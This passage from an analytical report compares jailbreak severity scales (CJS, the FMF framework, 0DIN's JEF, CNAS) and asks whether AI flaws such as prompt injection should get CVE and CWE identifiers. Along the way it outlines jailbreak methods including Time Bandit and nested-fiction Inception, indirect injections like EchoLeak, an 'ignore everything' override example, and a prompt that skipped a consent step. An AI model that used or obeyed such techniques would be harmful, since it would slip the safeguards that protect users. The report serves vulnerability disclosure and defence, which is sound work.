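Above zero, a point on any axis counts the same, so a jailbreak can make up for a point lost on capability gain with one gained on discoverability. A well-known technique that helps a little can therefore rank alongside an obscure one that helps a lot, although the obscure one might matter far more if a hostile government found it.

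The total sets a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is dangerous enough to need a response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The vendor has no quick way to fix the problem.
- The jailbreak is much worse in combination with other open findings.

The last reason covers the kind of small weakness that Microsoft's rules leave unrated. The ban on lowering the level also stops a vendor from downgrading an inconvenient result after scoring. But the vendor can still give low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain is enough to end the assessment.

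### Ratings that go out of date

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a serious rating. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

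Unlike CVSS, whose Base score doesn't change over time, CJS has no permanent part, so a level means little without a date. A useful record would also list the model version, the four axis scores and the tools the rater used for comparison. Like a CVSS vector string, these details would show how the rater reached the result.

Ratings can also rise. Discoverability rises when someone publishes the technique, and capability gain may rise if it also works on a newer, stronger model. Anyone keeping a record would need to add a new dated rating each time and keep the old one, since readers need the original rating to understand why a vendor acted as it did.

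A moving baseline makes it hard to measure progress. If a company reports ten High jailbreaks one year and four the next, its safeguards may have improved, or public tools may have caught up with its models. Separating the two effects would require rating the second year's jailbreaks against the first year's tools.

The baseline also creates a problem when several products fail together. Suppose three companies release models with the same new hacking ability, and one jailbreak works on all three. Each company could argue that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because attackers can use the other two. All three ratings would be zero, even though attackers would have an ability they lacked before. Raters could avoid this by excluding every model the jailbreak affects from the baseline.

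### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic still describes CJS as an early draft. The closest thing to a revision is the Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to CJS but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The FMF is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

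The FMF uses nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, and ease of deployment and discovery make up its likelihood. The final rating combines the two. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a famous but barely useful jailbreak should be less likely to score as high as a powerful one.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this as a service, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless the resulting attack is better than what they sell. The FMF adds that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that companies should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

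Some of the definitions may need work. A jailbreak gets the maximum score for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. But removing all the safeguards from a mediocre model might give attackers nothing new, which would be a reason to score it zero. A jailbreak needs to unlock only two unrelated kinds of cyberattack to get the maximum for scope, so it can get the same score as one that unlocks everything.

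### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program, had already built a scale that relies more on testing and less on judgement. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* sets out the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors affected, and BM is the share of models affected. RT (retargetability) is the share of test subjects on which the jailbreak works, and FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the successful outputs. 0DIN has four test subjects: making an illegal drug, making a nerve agent, reproducing a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, and stating facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which some Chinese models suppress.

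0DIN's first example is a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces outputs averaging 80% for quality. 0DIN gives the result as 6.77, but its own terms add up to 6.93:

10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.198 + 0.24) = 6.93

The second example uses real tests of a published jailbreak on 15 models from seven vendors. It worked on nine models from five vendors and on two of three subjects, with an average quality of 41%. For its bounty program, 0DIN divides by five vendors and ten models, however many the researcher tested. The jailbreak therefore gets full marks for vendors and 0.9 for models, and scores 7.06. With the true shares, five-sevenths and nine-fifteenths, it would score about 5.9. 0DIN fixed the denominators to keep scores consistent as its list of models changes, but this lets a researcher raise a score by testing more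 models.

The fidelity term can also lower a jailbreak's score when it is found to affect more models. Suppose a jailbreak works on two models with an average quality of 80%, and then on a third from the same vendor with a quality of 20%. The extra model adds 0.15 points, but the average quality falls to 60%, which subtracts 0.6 points.

A more basic weakness is that JEF has no term for capability gain. Each subject counts equally towards retargetability, even though any good library has a novel's first chapter and the facts about Tiananmen Square but not working instructions for a nerve agent. 0DIN's bounty rules do include a rough baseline, which affects who gets paid but not the score. For the drug and copyright tests, a jailbreak must work on at least one model outside the list of models that 0DIN considers too permissive.

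CNAS proposes another four axes. Universality is similar to breadth. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the output is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain the technique. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent.

| What affects the rating | CJS | FMF | CNAS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
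| Help beyond existing tools | Yes, and zero ends the scoring | Yes, and it limits the other scores | Yes | No |
| Range of harmful tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effort needed to use it | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| How easily attackers can get it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of models and vendors affected | No | No | No | Yes, 40% of the score |

JEF's advantage is that outsiders can check it. The software is open source, and two people who run the same tests on the same models should get similar scores. Capability gain is closer to what matters, but to rate it, someone has to know what attackers can already do and how much an expert would benefit. JEF's count of affected vendors would be a useful addition to CJS, because each company whose models are affected has to fix the jailbreak separately.

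### Who does the grading

Vendors make most of these judgements about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies have a reason to understate severity because they advertise how well their models resist outside testers. Companies may also fear that a written record of a serious jailbreak would help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that vendors often grade by unpublished rubrics, so one company may have little interest in a finding that another treats as top severity.

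Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* bases rewards on "an internal grading rubric" and leaves the decision to the company. The program covers jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants can't discuss even a fixed jailbreak elsewhere without permission, and it's unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

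Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit through HackerOne without signing such an agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The program doesn't pay submitters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the two programs differ more because of political pressure after the suspension than because of any difference in danger.

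Their evidence that companies grade too low is weaker and rests mainly on incentives and personal experience. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, writes that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. These accounts show that reporting works badly, but nobody has compared companies' ratings with independent ratings of the same jailbreaks.

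Google avoids having to grade jailbreaks by excluding them from its bounty program. Besides the reasons it gave in 2024, it argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback buttons, which let them report a single bad answer but not describe a method, and they received no confirmation that anyone had received the report. Google's earlier objection that a jailbreak's impact is hard to assess is weaker now that the company has helped draft a scale for measuring it.

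Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to sign off on the decision, and it should appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would:

- accept reports all year and grade them on a shared scale;
- notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time;
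- give companies a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher can publish;
- pay researchers from a fund supported by the companies, and publish figures on severity and repair times.

The template is CERT/CC, which has done similar work for ordinary vulnerabilities since 1988 and already receives some AI reports through a new tool called FLARE-AI. Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing industry group such as OWASP to maintain the scale, since people may not trust one owned by the companies it rates. CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce and grade jailbreaks. The two bodies could draw on classified knowledge of what attackers can do, but in June the government was a party to the dispute over severity.

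To grade jailbreaks independently, the clearinghouse would need the full technique, access to the affected models and experts who could compare the output with existing tools. A brief vendor description, like the one that probably misled the NVD about SearchLeak, would not be enough. The clearinghouse would then hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place, and would have to protect them at least as well as the companies do.

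## Whether AI failures should get CVE identifiers

Two companies can't usefully compare their ratings of a jailbreak unless they know they are rating the same one. CVE identifiers solve this problem for ordinary software. A CVE record doesn't have to include a severity score, but other organisations attach their own scores to the identifier.

### What a CVE record needs

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require a record to name at least one affected product, state the type of vulnerability and link to a public source with details. The record should also identify the affected versions, and dates can help with this.

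A CNA first has to decide that a vulnerability exists. The CVE Program's definition covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules don't settle whether this includes jailbreaks. A researcher could argue that it does, since the vendor has a policy against giving out weapons instructions, but the vendor could reply that this is a content policy unrelated to security.

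If the vendor is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it usually decides first whether to assign an identifier. If it refuses one for a published vulnerability, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide instead. If the Root decides there is a vulnerability, it tells another CNA, often one that acts as a last resort, to assign the identifier.

The rules favour assigning an identifier in doubtful cases. A CNA can't refuse solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud, and it should assign an identifier if it can't decide after a reasonable effort. It needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, but the rules set no minimum success rate, so an attack that works 5% of the time could qualify. The vendor doesn't need to have a fix.

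The table applies these requirements to four kinds of AI failure.

| Where the failure occurs | Product and versions | Violated guarantee | Who assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library that loads models | A named package with numbered releases | Usually clear, such as code running on the user's machine | The maintainer, or another CNA if the maintainer isn't one |
| An assistant run as a service | A named service, but customers may not know the version | Clear if an outsider gets a user's data | Usually the vendor |
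| A downloadable model | A fixed file, plus copies and retrained versions | Often unclear until an application gives the model data or tools | The publisher, or another CNA |
| A behaviour shared by many models | Many products with no version in common | Often unclear | Each vendor for its own product |

Vulnerabilities in a software library are the easy case for CVE identifiers. CERT/CC has published a note on deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, that affect version 2.4.0 and earlier. Deserialization turns saved data back into working objects. If the software does this carelessly, an attacker can hide code in a saved file, and the code runs when someone loads the file. As with Prompty, this is a conventional software mistake in an AI product.

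Whether a flaw in a hosted assistant should get a CVE identifier depends mainly on whether anyone outside the vendor needs the record. The CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and Microsoft obtained an identifier for EchoLeak, which affected such a product. But OpenAI (2025) says in its CVE policy that it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It assigns identifiers mainly for software it distributes, and it excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

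OpenAI could defend this by saying that customers have nothing to install when it fixes its own servers. This defense is only partly convincing, because the rules also recommend an identifier when other parties need to assess their risk. For example, a company whose assistant may have leaked its mail would want to find out what the attacker took, even if the vendor has already fixed the flaw.

A downloadable model is in some ways a better candidate for an identifier than a hosted one. The file doesn't change after someone downloads it, and its publisher can't replace the copies on other people's computers, so users have to act themselves. But it is harder to say what guarantee a failure breaks, because a file of weights has no mailbox to leak or permissions to abuse until someone builds it into an application. CNAs would also have to decide how to treat retrained versions. The rules give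 products a single identifier if they share the same vulnerable code, but don't specify how this applies to two models that share some of their weights.

It is hardest to decide how many identifiers to assign when many products share a behaviour. Products that don't share code should get separate identifiers, so prompt injection could need one for every assistant on the market. Another rule gives a single identifier to a function or specification that nobody can use securely, so prompt injection might instead get one identifier covering every language model, which would give customers nothing they could act on.

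Another rule makes it difficult to get an identifier for a jailbreak. Bypassing a detector shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the vendor explicitly claims the product detects a specific pattern. A safety filter is a kind of detector, so a vendor that promises to block requests for nerve agents is more likely to receive a CVE than one that promises nothing. The DEF CON bounty for OLMo had the same drawback because it judged reports against the model's documentation.

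The rules are also relevant to LayerX's calendar attack. Under these rules, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to those settings should not. Anthropic answered that the user had chosen this setup, which fits the exemption quite well. LayerX could reply that the extensions come with full system privileges, which the user didn't set. Anthropic was not a CNA when it declined the report in February 2026. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that it became one on 28 July, so it would now make the first decision on a similar case.

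### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program's AI working group spent the winter of 2024–25 trying to agree on what deserves an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January describe a draft statement of the Program's position and a plan to revise it as more people commented. Two weeks later, the group told the Board about a survey on the subject, which had "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). The group was also trying to clarify basic distinctions, such as the one between a model and a system.

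The guidance came out on 18 February 2025 as a blog post called "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities". The CVE Program (2025) then sought comments from other AI groups and from CNAs. The post was part of the discussion, but the operational rules remain binding. The group had been preparing "guardrails" for assigning identifiers and publishing records, but a CNA must still judge each AI report against the general definition of a vulnerability.

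By October 2025, the group had drafted a more practical playbook for organisations that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month say the playbook covers prompt injection and faults in how software loads saved models. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. *Models and Systems* (2025), a talk at VulnCon, the annual conference of FIRST and the CVE Program, made the same argument.

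The underlying cause of an attack like EchoLeak is that the model follows instructions in a stranger's email, but the damage occurs because an application gave the model access to private data and a way to send it out. The identifier goes to the model or the application, depending on which one a CVE Numbering Authority treats as having the weakness.

### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* presents the most detailed case for leaving models out. NVIDIA divides most proposed model CVEs into three categories:

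- Faults in the application or framework around a model, such as insecure session handling. These deserve a CVE, but against that software.
- Supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights or poisoned datasets. NVIDIA would usually track these with supply-chain security tools.
- Statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data, bias or giving wrong answers to manipulated inputs. NVIDIA doesn't consider these vulnerabilities.

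It then proposes two test questions: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no.

NVIDIA's main analogy is blind SQL injection, where an attacker sends crafted queries through an insecure application and extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the queries on. NVIDIA argues that a model is like the database, so developers should control access to the model and watch for malicious inputs.

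The analogy between SQL injection and prompt injection fails because prompt injection has no comparable fix. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, so an application developer can limit the damage but can't make the model ignore every planted instruction. Blaming the application for all prompt injection makes its developer responsible for a problem that nobody knows how to fix completely.

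NVIDIA's first question also excludes too much. A model that follows planted instructions is performing inference normally, so on NVIDIA's view it hasn't failed. But ordinary vulnerable software also runs exactly as written. The result is a vulnerability because it breaks a guarantee to the user.

The second question is more persuasive. A CVE record for susceptibility to jailbreaks would apply to every model. Models differ greatly in how often attacks succeed, as the Gray Swan figures show, and a buyer would want to know this. But a published benchmark expresses that difference in degree better than a CVE record, which lists a product as affected, unaffected or unknown.

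NVIDIA allows one exception, accepting that a model may deserve a CVE if someone has poisoned its training data to plant a backdoor, such as a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier give the wrong label. Such a model is a specific file that misbehaves in a repeatable way. NVIDIA still thinks checking where models come from is often a better defence. The CVE Program's rules similarly let CNAs treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

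### AI as ordinary software

CISA staff have argued since 2023 that AI needs no special treatment. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring call AI "a type of software system" and say its developers must adopt identifiers such as CVE IDs. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* cites Spring's VulnCon 2026 talk, "AI Systems Are Software Systems".

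Lai and Spring accept that some problems are specific to AI. Inputs that make a model misclassify an image are conceptually similar to ordinary malformed inputs but need different defences. But they think these problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker can also change a model's output by breaking into the server that runs it.

Like NVIDIA, Lai and Spring put conventional faults in the surrounding software first, but they differ from NVIDIA on the model itself. They want companies to list models and their training data in software bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's components. A company could then quickly check whether it uses a backdoored model, provided the warning's identifier is attached to the model. If every application built on the model had its own CVE instead, the company might miss an application it had built itself.

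### The case for naming model failures

People who want more identifiers worry mainly about failures that have no shared name. In *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller notes that CVE identifiers let defenders match warnings, scans and patches from different suppliers. Keller argues that AI has no equivalent, which makes reporting inconsistent and repairs uneven. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) similarly argues that existing databases are designed for static faults in code and don't cover problems that come from a model's behaviour or training data.

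Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reports that DEF CON organisers, after running public tests of AI models, concluded that one-off tests miss too much because AI vulnerabilities appear unpredictably. The organisers want companies and researchers to track flaws continuously in a system similar to CVE.

RAND, a US research organisation, has been more cautious. In a 2025 VulnCon talk, *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, its researchers considered whether existing frameworks can adapt to AI or whether the field needs new ones. They compared current schemes, including CVE and CVSS, but a published review of the talk found no new data in it. In a 2026 RAND paper, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues call for clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and fitting them into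 existing systems. They also recommend tests that allow for random variation in a model's behaviour. Such criteria would help a CNA decide which model failures should get CVE identifiers and which should not.

*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes the most specific request. It calls for a catalogue and identifiers for AI risks, and suggests building on existing systems because companies already use them. It says the CVE Program has historically excluded "harmful artifacts, such as backdoored AI models or poisoned datasets".

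Palo Alto Networks somewhat overstates the exclusion. The CVE Program's rules do bar identifiers for general-purpose malicious code, so a model built as malware probably can't have one, but a trusted model that an attacker has altered can. A poisoned dataset is harder to classify because it may never reach customers as a product, and the same data could harm one model but not another.

A CVE identifier seems most justified when people outside the vendor could use it to find out whether they are affected and what they should do. For example, if a public download site hosts a backdoored model, users can look for the file and delete it. An identifier wouldn't help in this way with models' general tendency to invent package names, because users of every model need to take the same precautions.

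### Prompt injection in CVE records

CNAs already issue identifiers for prompt injection in particular products. A record listed in GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue (a task or bug report) in GitLab, a software development platform. The record lists the exact versions affected, such as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so customers can tell whether they need to update.

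GitLab's record also includes a CVSS score of 6.4, with Attack Complexity rated High. That score fits the formula only if the attacker needs a low-privilege account and some action by another user. The record rates the loss of integrity as High, although the description mentions only reading data. Without an integrity loss, the score would be 4.8. An identifier therefore makes clear which problem people are discussing, but it doesn't guarantee that the rating matches the description.

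Amazon issued an identifier in August 2026 for a fault in its Strands Agents Tools, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The tool that runs Python code normally asks a person for consent first. A crafted prompt could use a second tool to pass a setting that switched the agent to non-interactive mode, so the code ran without approval. Version 0.8.5 prevents the model from skipping the consent step this way, though the model may still follow malicious prompts.

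A prompt injection vulnerability can keep its CVE identifier even when developers blame the user's code. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), a crafted email could make the Gmail component of LangChain, a popular set of tools for building AI applications, run an attacker's code. LangChain's developers reply that the danger came from code a user had written without following their security advice. MITRE, which runs the CVE Program's daily operations and had assigned the identifier itself, kept the record, marked it as disputed and added the developers' objection.

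The CVE record names LangChain and a version number in its description, but the fields for vendor, product and version all contain "n/a", so a scanner that relies on those fields can't identify the software. IBM later published a security bulletin saying that one of its products contained a vulnerable version of langchain_core, a LangChain package. The bulletin includes the developers' objection, so IBM's customers received a warning about a vulnerability whose existence was disputed.

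CISA scored the LangChain record 9.8 and judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control. Under CISA's directive to federal agencies, those judgments would give an agency three days to fix a publicly exposed system. None of the directive's four questions concerns the "disputed" tag, so an agency that agreed with LangChain's developers would still have to treat the problem as urgent.

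CVE Board members have discussed whether a group with varied perspectives should make a final decision in such cases. Others prefer to show both sides and let customers decide based on how they use the product. Showing both sides seems right for LangChain, because the danger depends on what each customer has built with it. But customers can only judge the danger if the record identifies which code creates it.

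### CERT/CC's notes on chatbots

CERT/CC has given several jailbreaks its own public reference numbers without needing CVE identifiers. Its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covers a jailbreak called Time Bandit, in which the attacker asks ChatGPT about a particular period in history and then uses that setting to get past its safeguards.

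CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes two jailbreaks that work on many products. In the first, called Inception, the attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safeguards don't apply. In the other, the attacker asks the model how it should not answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and normal questions.

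CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The other jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on each service. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but said that their reach increased the risk. 0DIN's scoring formula also accounts for reach by giving points for the number of vendors affected.

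Seven companies have entries in CERT/CC's note, but only DeepSeek had sent a statement. It said that the supposed system prompt in the researcher's example was a hallucination, and it called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected", even though the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services and the company didn't deny that the jailbreak worked.

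The machine-readable version of the note is worse. CERT/CC explains that the format can mark products only as known to be affected or known not to be affected. The file therefore omits companies whose status is unknown and lists only DeepSeek, as not affected by Inception. A program that reads the file finds no affected products, even though the written note reports a problem in eight services.

A CVE record could at least have listed products from the companies that did not respond as "unknown". But the rules would probably have required separate identifiers, since the services have different owners and each company can change its own safeguards. A single note is more useful for a shared jailbreak because it shows that the same technique works across services. The note would be even more useful if it included the model versions tested, the success rates, and the date each company fixed the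 problem.

### Flaws that AI finds

Discussions of AI and CVE often combine two subjects: what to do about flaws in AI systems, such as prompt injection in Copilot, and how to handle the large number of ordinary software vulnerabilities that AI tools now discover. Most of the CVE Program's recent work on AI concerns the second.

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). Some participants described at least a tenfold increase in vulnerability reports, including duplicates and convincing descriptions of bugs that didn't exist. Prompt attacks and data leaks appear only briefly in the notes, in a summary of written comments about the new risks of using AI.

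Vulnerability discoveries have increased. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that a set of notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Its findings had led to 230 CVE records. These figures don't measure how often AI systems themselves are vulnerable.

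AI companies can now take part in the CVE Program as vendors, who decide whether reports about their own products deserve identifiers, and as researchers, who can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's software. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

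The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for the research role over a six-month trial. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They can't assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA. If Anthropic's models found a prompt injection in ChatGPT, for example, Anthropic couldn't use the pilot to assign it an identifier, because OpenAI is a CNA. The pilot therefore does little to resolve disputes about flaws in the leading AI products.

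The flood of reports could still affect those disputes. When a vendor refuses a report, the researcher depends on a Root and a CNA of last resort. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that these CNAs face growing queues and often have to decide with incomplete technical information. Judging whether a jailbreak violates an implicit security policy takes time, and they will have to do it while also handling thousands of simpler reports.

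In April 2026, similar pressure led NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, to stop trying to analyse every CVE. ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’* reports that the agency now concentrates on the most severe ones. NIST later asked the public how to modernise the database, partly to make it more automated and transparent.

Experts who spoke to ITPro recommended making records easy for software to read and having vendors and researchers supply most of the analysis, which the NVD would combine. Better product fields would have helped with the LangChain record. Relying on vendors to rate severity is riskier when the vendor also decides whether a typed question counts as user interaction.

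Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, is less worried about the NVD's retreat. In *Dispatch from VulnCon* (2026), he writes that CISA's Vulnrichment programme, which adds its own data to CVE records, has mostly replaced the NVD as the source of first risk ratings when vendors don't provide them. The LangChain record supports this, since its only score came from CISA. But SearchLeak already had a score from Microsoft, and the NVD's separate score showed that Microsoft's rating was open to dispute. If the NVD skips vulnerabilities that vendors rate as Medium, a rating that is too low could also prevent the second assessment that might have corrected it.

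## Weakness lists and flaw reports beyond CVE

Many AI failures will never get a CVE identifier, but people can still record them by naming the type of weakness behind each one or by using a reporting scheme that isn't limited to vulnerabilities.

### CWE entries for AI

MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of weakness. Each CWE number refers to a kind of mistake, such as SQL injection, that can occur in many products. CVE records often include a CWE number to show the type of vulnerability.

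Since November 2024, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual". A CWE number can't replace a severity rating, because the same weakness might make one chatbot produce a racial slur and let an attacker run code in a product that executes the model's output.

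MITRE's first example is an application that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two numbers, but an attacker adds an instruction to ignore everything else and write a pirate's poem about parrots. The developer can fix this by accepting only input formatted as CWE numbers. An email has no fixed format, so this fix wouldn't work for an email assistant. MITRE still rates cleaning the input as highly effective against this weakness, which seems too optimistic for products that read ordinary text.

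CNAs may use CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, in CVE records, but MITRE cautions that a different entry may fit jailbreaks and indirect injections. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in content from a third party. EchoLeak, one of the best-known prompt injections, was of this kind, so CWE-1427 may not fit it.

MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that don't adequately check a generative model's output against their "security, content, or privacy policy". It is probably the closest match for an email summary that shows an attacker's bank account number. However, the only consequence MITRE lists is that the output could control other agents or tools. It doesn't mention that a person might believe the output.

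MITRE also discourages CNAs from using CWE-1426, because people often misinterpret it and its wording may change. MITRE's AI working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and published it quickly, intending to add to it later. As of April 2025, MITRE recommended CWE-77, the general entry for command injection, for most prompt injections, even though CWE-1427 already existed. CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, so either choice is defensible, but anyone who searches for only one will miss some cases.

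Another MITRE entry, *CWE-1434*, covers model settings that cause "an unacceptably high rate" of errors. In its example, a developer sets a coding assistant's temperature to 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2. The assistant is then more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist, which makes slopsquatting easier. MITRE suggests a temperature of 0.2 and an independent check that each package exists.

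This definition unusually includes a failure rate, but MITRE doesn't say what rate is unacceptable. It says developers have to find the best temperature by testing. As of September 2025, MITRE knew of no clear example of this weakness among CVE records. It suggests that reports may describe the damage rather than the setting that caused it, and that outside researchers often can't see the settings.

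### What the AI category leaves unsettled

In April 2026, MITRE put these three entries in a new category for AI-specific weaknesses, number 1446. The fourth member, CWE-1039, covers altered inputs that fool a recognition system. CNAs can't assign the category itself to a vulnerability because it is only a heading for browsing the list. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) explains that version 5.0 of CWE, released in October, renamed categories "groupings" to reduce confusion with another term.

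A companion category covers ordinary weaknesses that often appear in AI products. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* combines the two categories and lists 17 weaknesses, 13 of which also occur in software without AI. One is the unsafe loading of saved data, as in PyTorch Lightning. Another is running a program with unnecessary privileges, which MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency". An agent that can delete files it has no reason to touch therefore has the same weakness as a program that needlessly runs as an administrator.

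The main research gap is that analysts still struggle to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. MITRE says research has concentrated on attacks and on how AI systems are built. For example, "prompt injection" describes what the attacker did in EchoLeak, but a developer can't tell from that label whether to change the model, its access to private files or the way the chat window loads images.

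Few CVE records use the new entries so far. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 records that cite CWE-1427, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three that cite CWE-1426. One of the three is for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, so at least one CNA used the entry despite MITRE's advice. These small counts don't show that prompt injection is rare, because CNAs may file it under CWE-77 and many cases never get a CVE record.

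### AVID and ATLAS

A CWE entry describes a type of mistake rather than a particular failure. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects individual cases that people submit and sorts them under security, ethics and performance. In ATLAS, MITRE describes the tactics attackers use against AI systems and collects reports of real attacks. The table shows how each catalogue could describe EchoLeak.

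| Catalogue | What an entry mainly records | EchoLeak as an entry |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | A type of weakness | Failure to separate instructions from outside data |
| CVE | A vulnerability in a named product | A data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Planting instructions in an email the assistant will read |
| AVID | A case of failure | Copilot leaking private data, under "security" |

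AVID can include failures that involve no attacker, such as biased or inaccurate answers, whereas ATLAS focuses on attacks. If an assistant invents a package name, AVID could include that failure immediately, while ATLAS would become relevant once someone registered the name to spread malware.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, mostly as they stood in the second half of 2025. The ATLAS form had 53 fields, 15 of them required, while AVID's had between 13 and 19, with six required. Of the two, only ATLAS had a process for sharing reports with other organisations, and only AVID had a route to making them public.

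### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

These catalogues don't settle what happens when a vendor denies that a reported behaviour is a problem. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for this. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", so a report doesn't have to show a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

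The vendor sets out the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes an AI system. Intent is what the system is for, with measurable promises where possible. For example, a vendor might promise that its malware detector wrongly flags 0.1% of safe files and misses 10% of malicious ones, for any customer with more than 100 devices. The scope section lists known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within a year.

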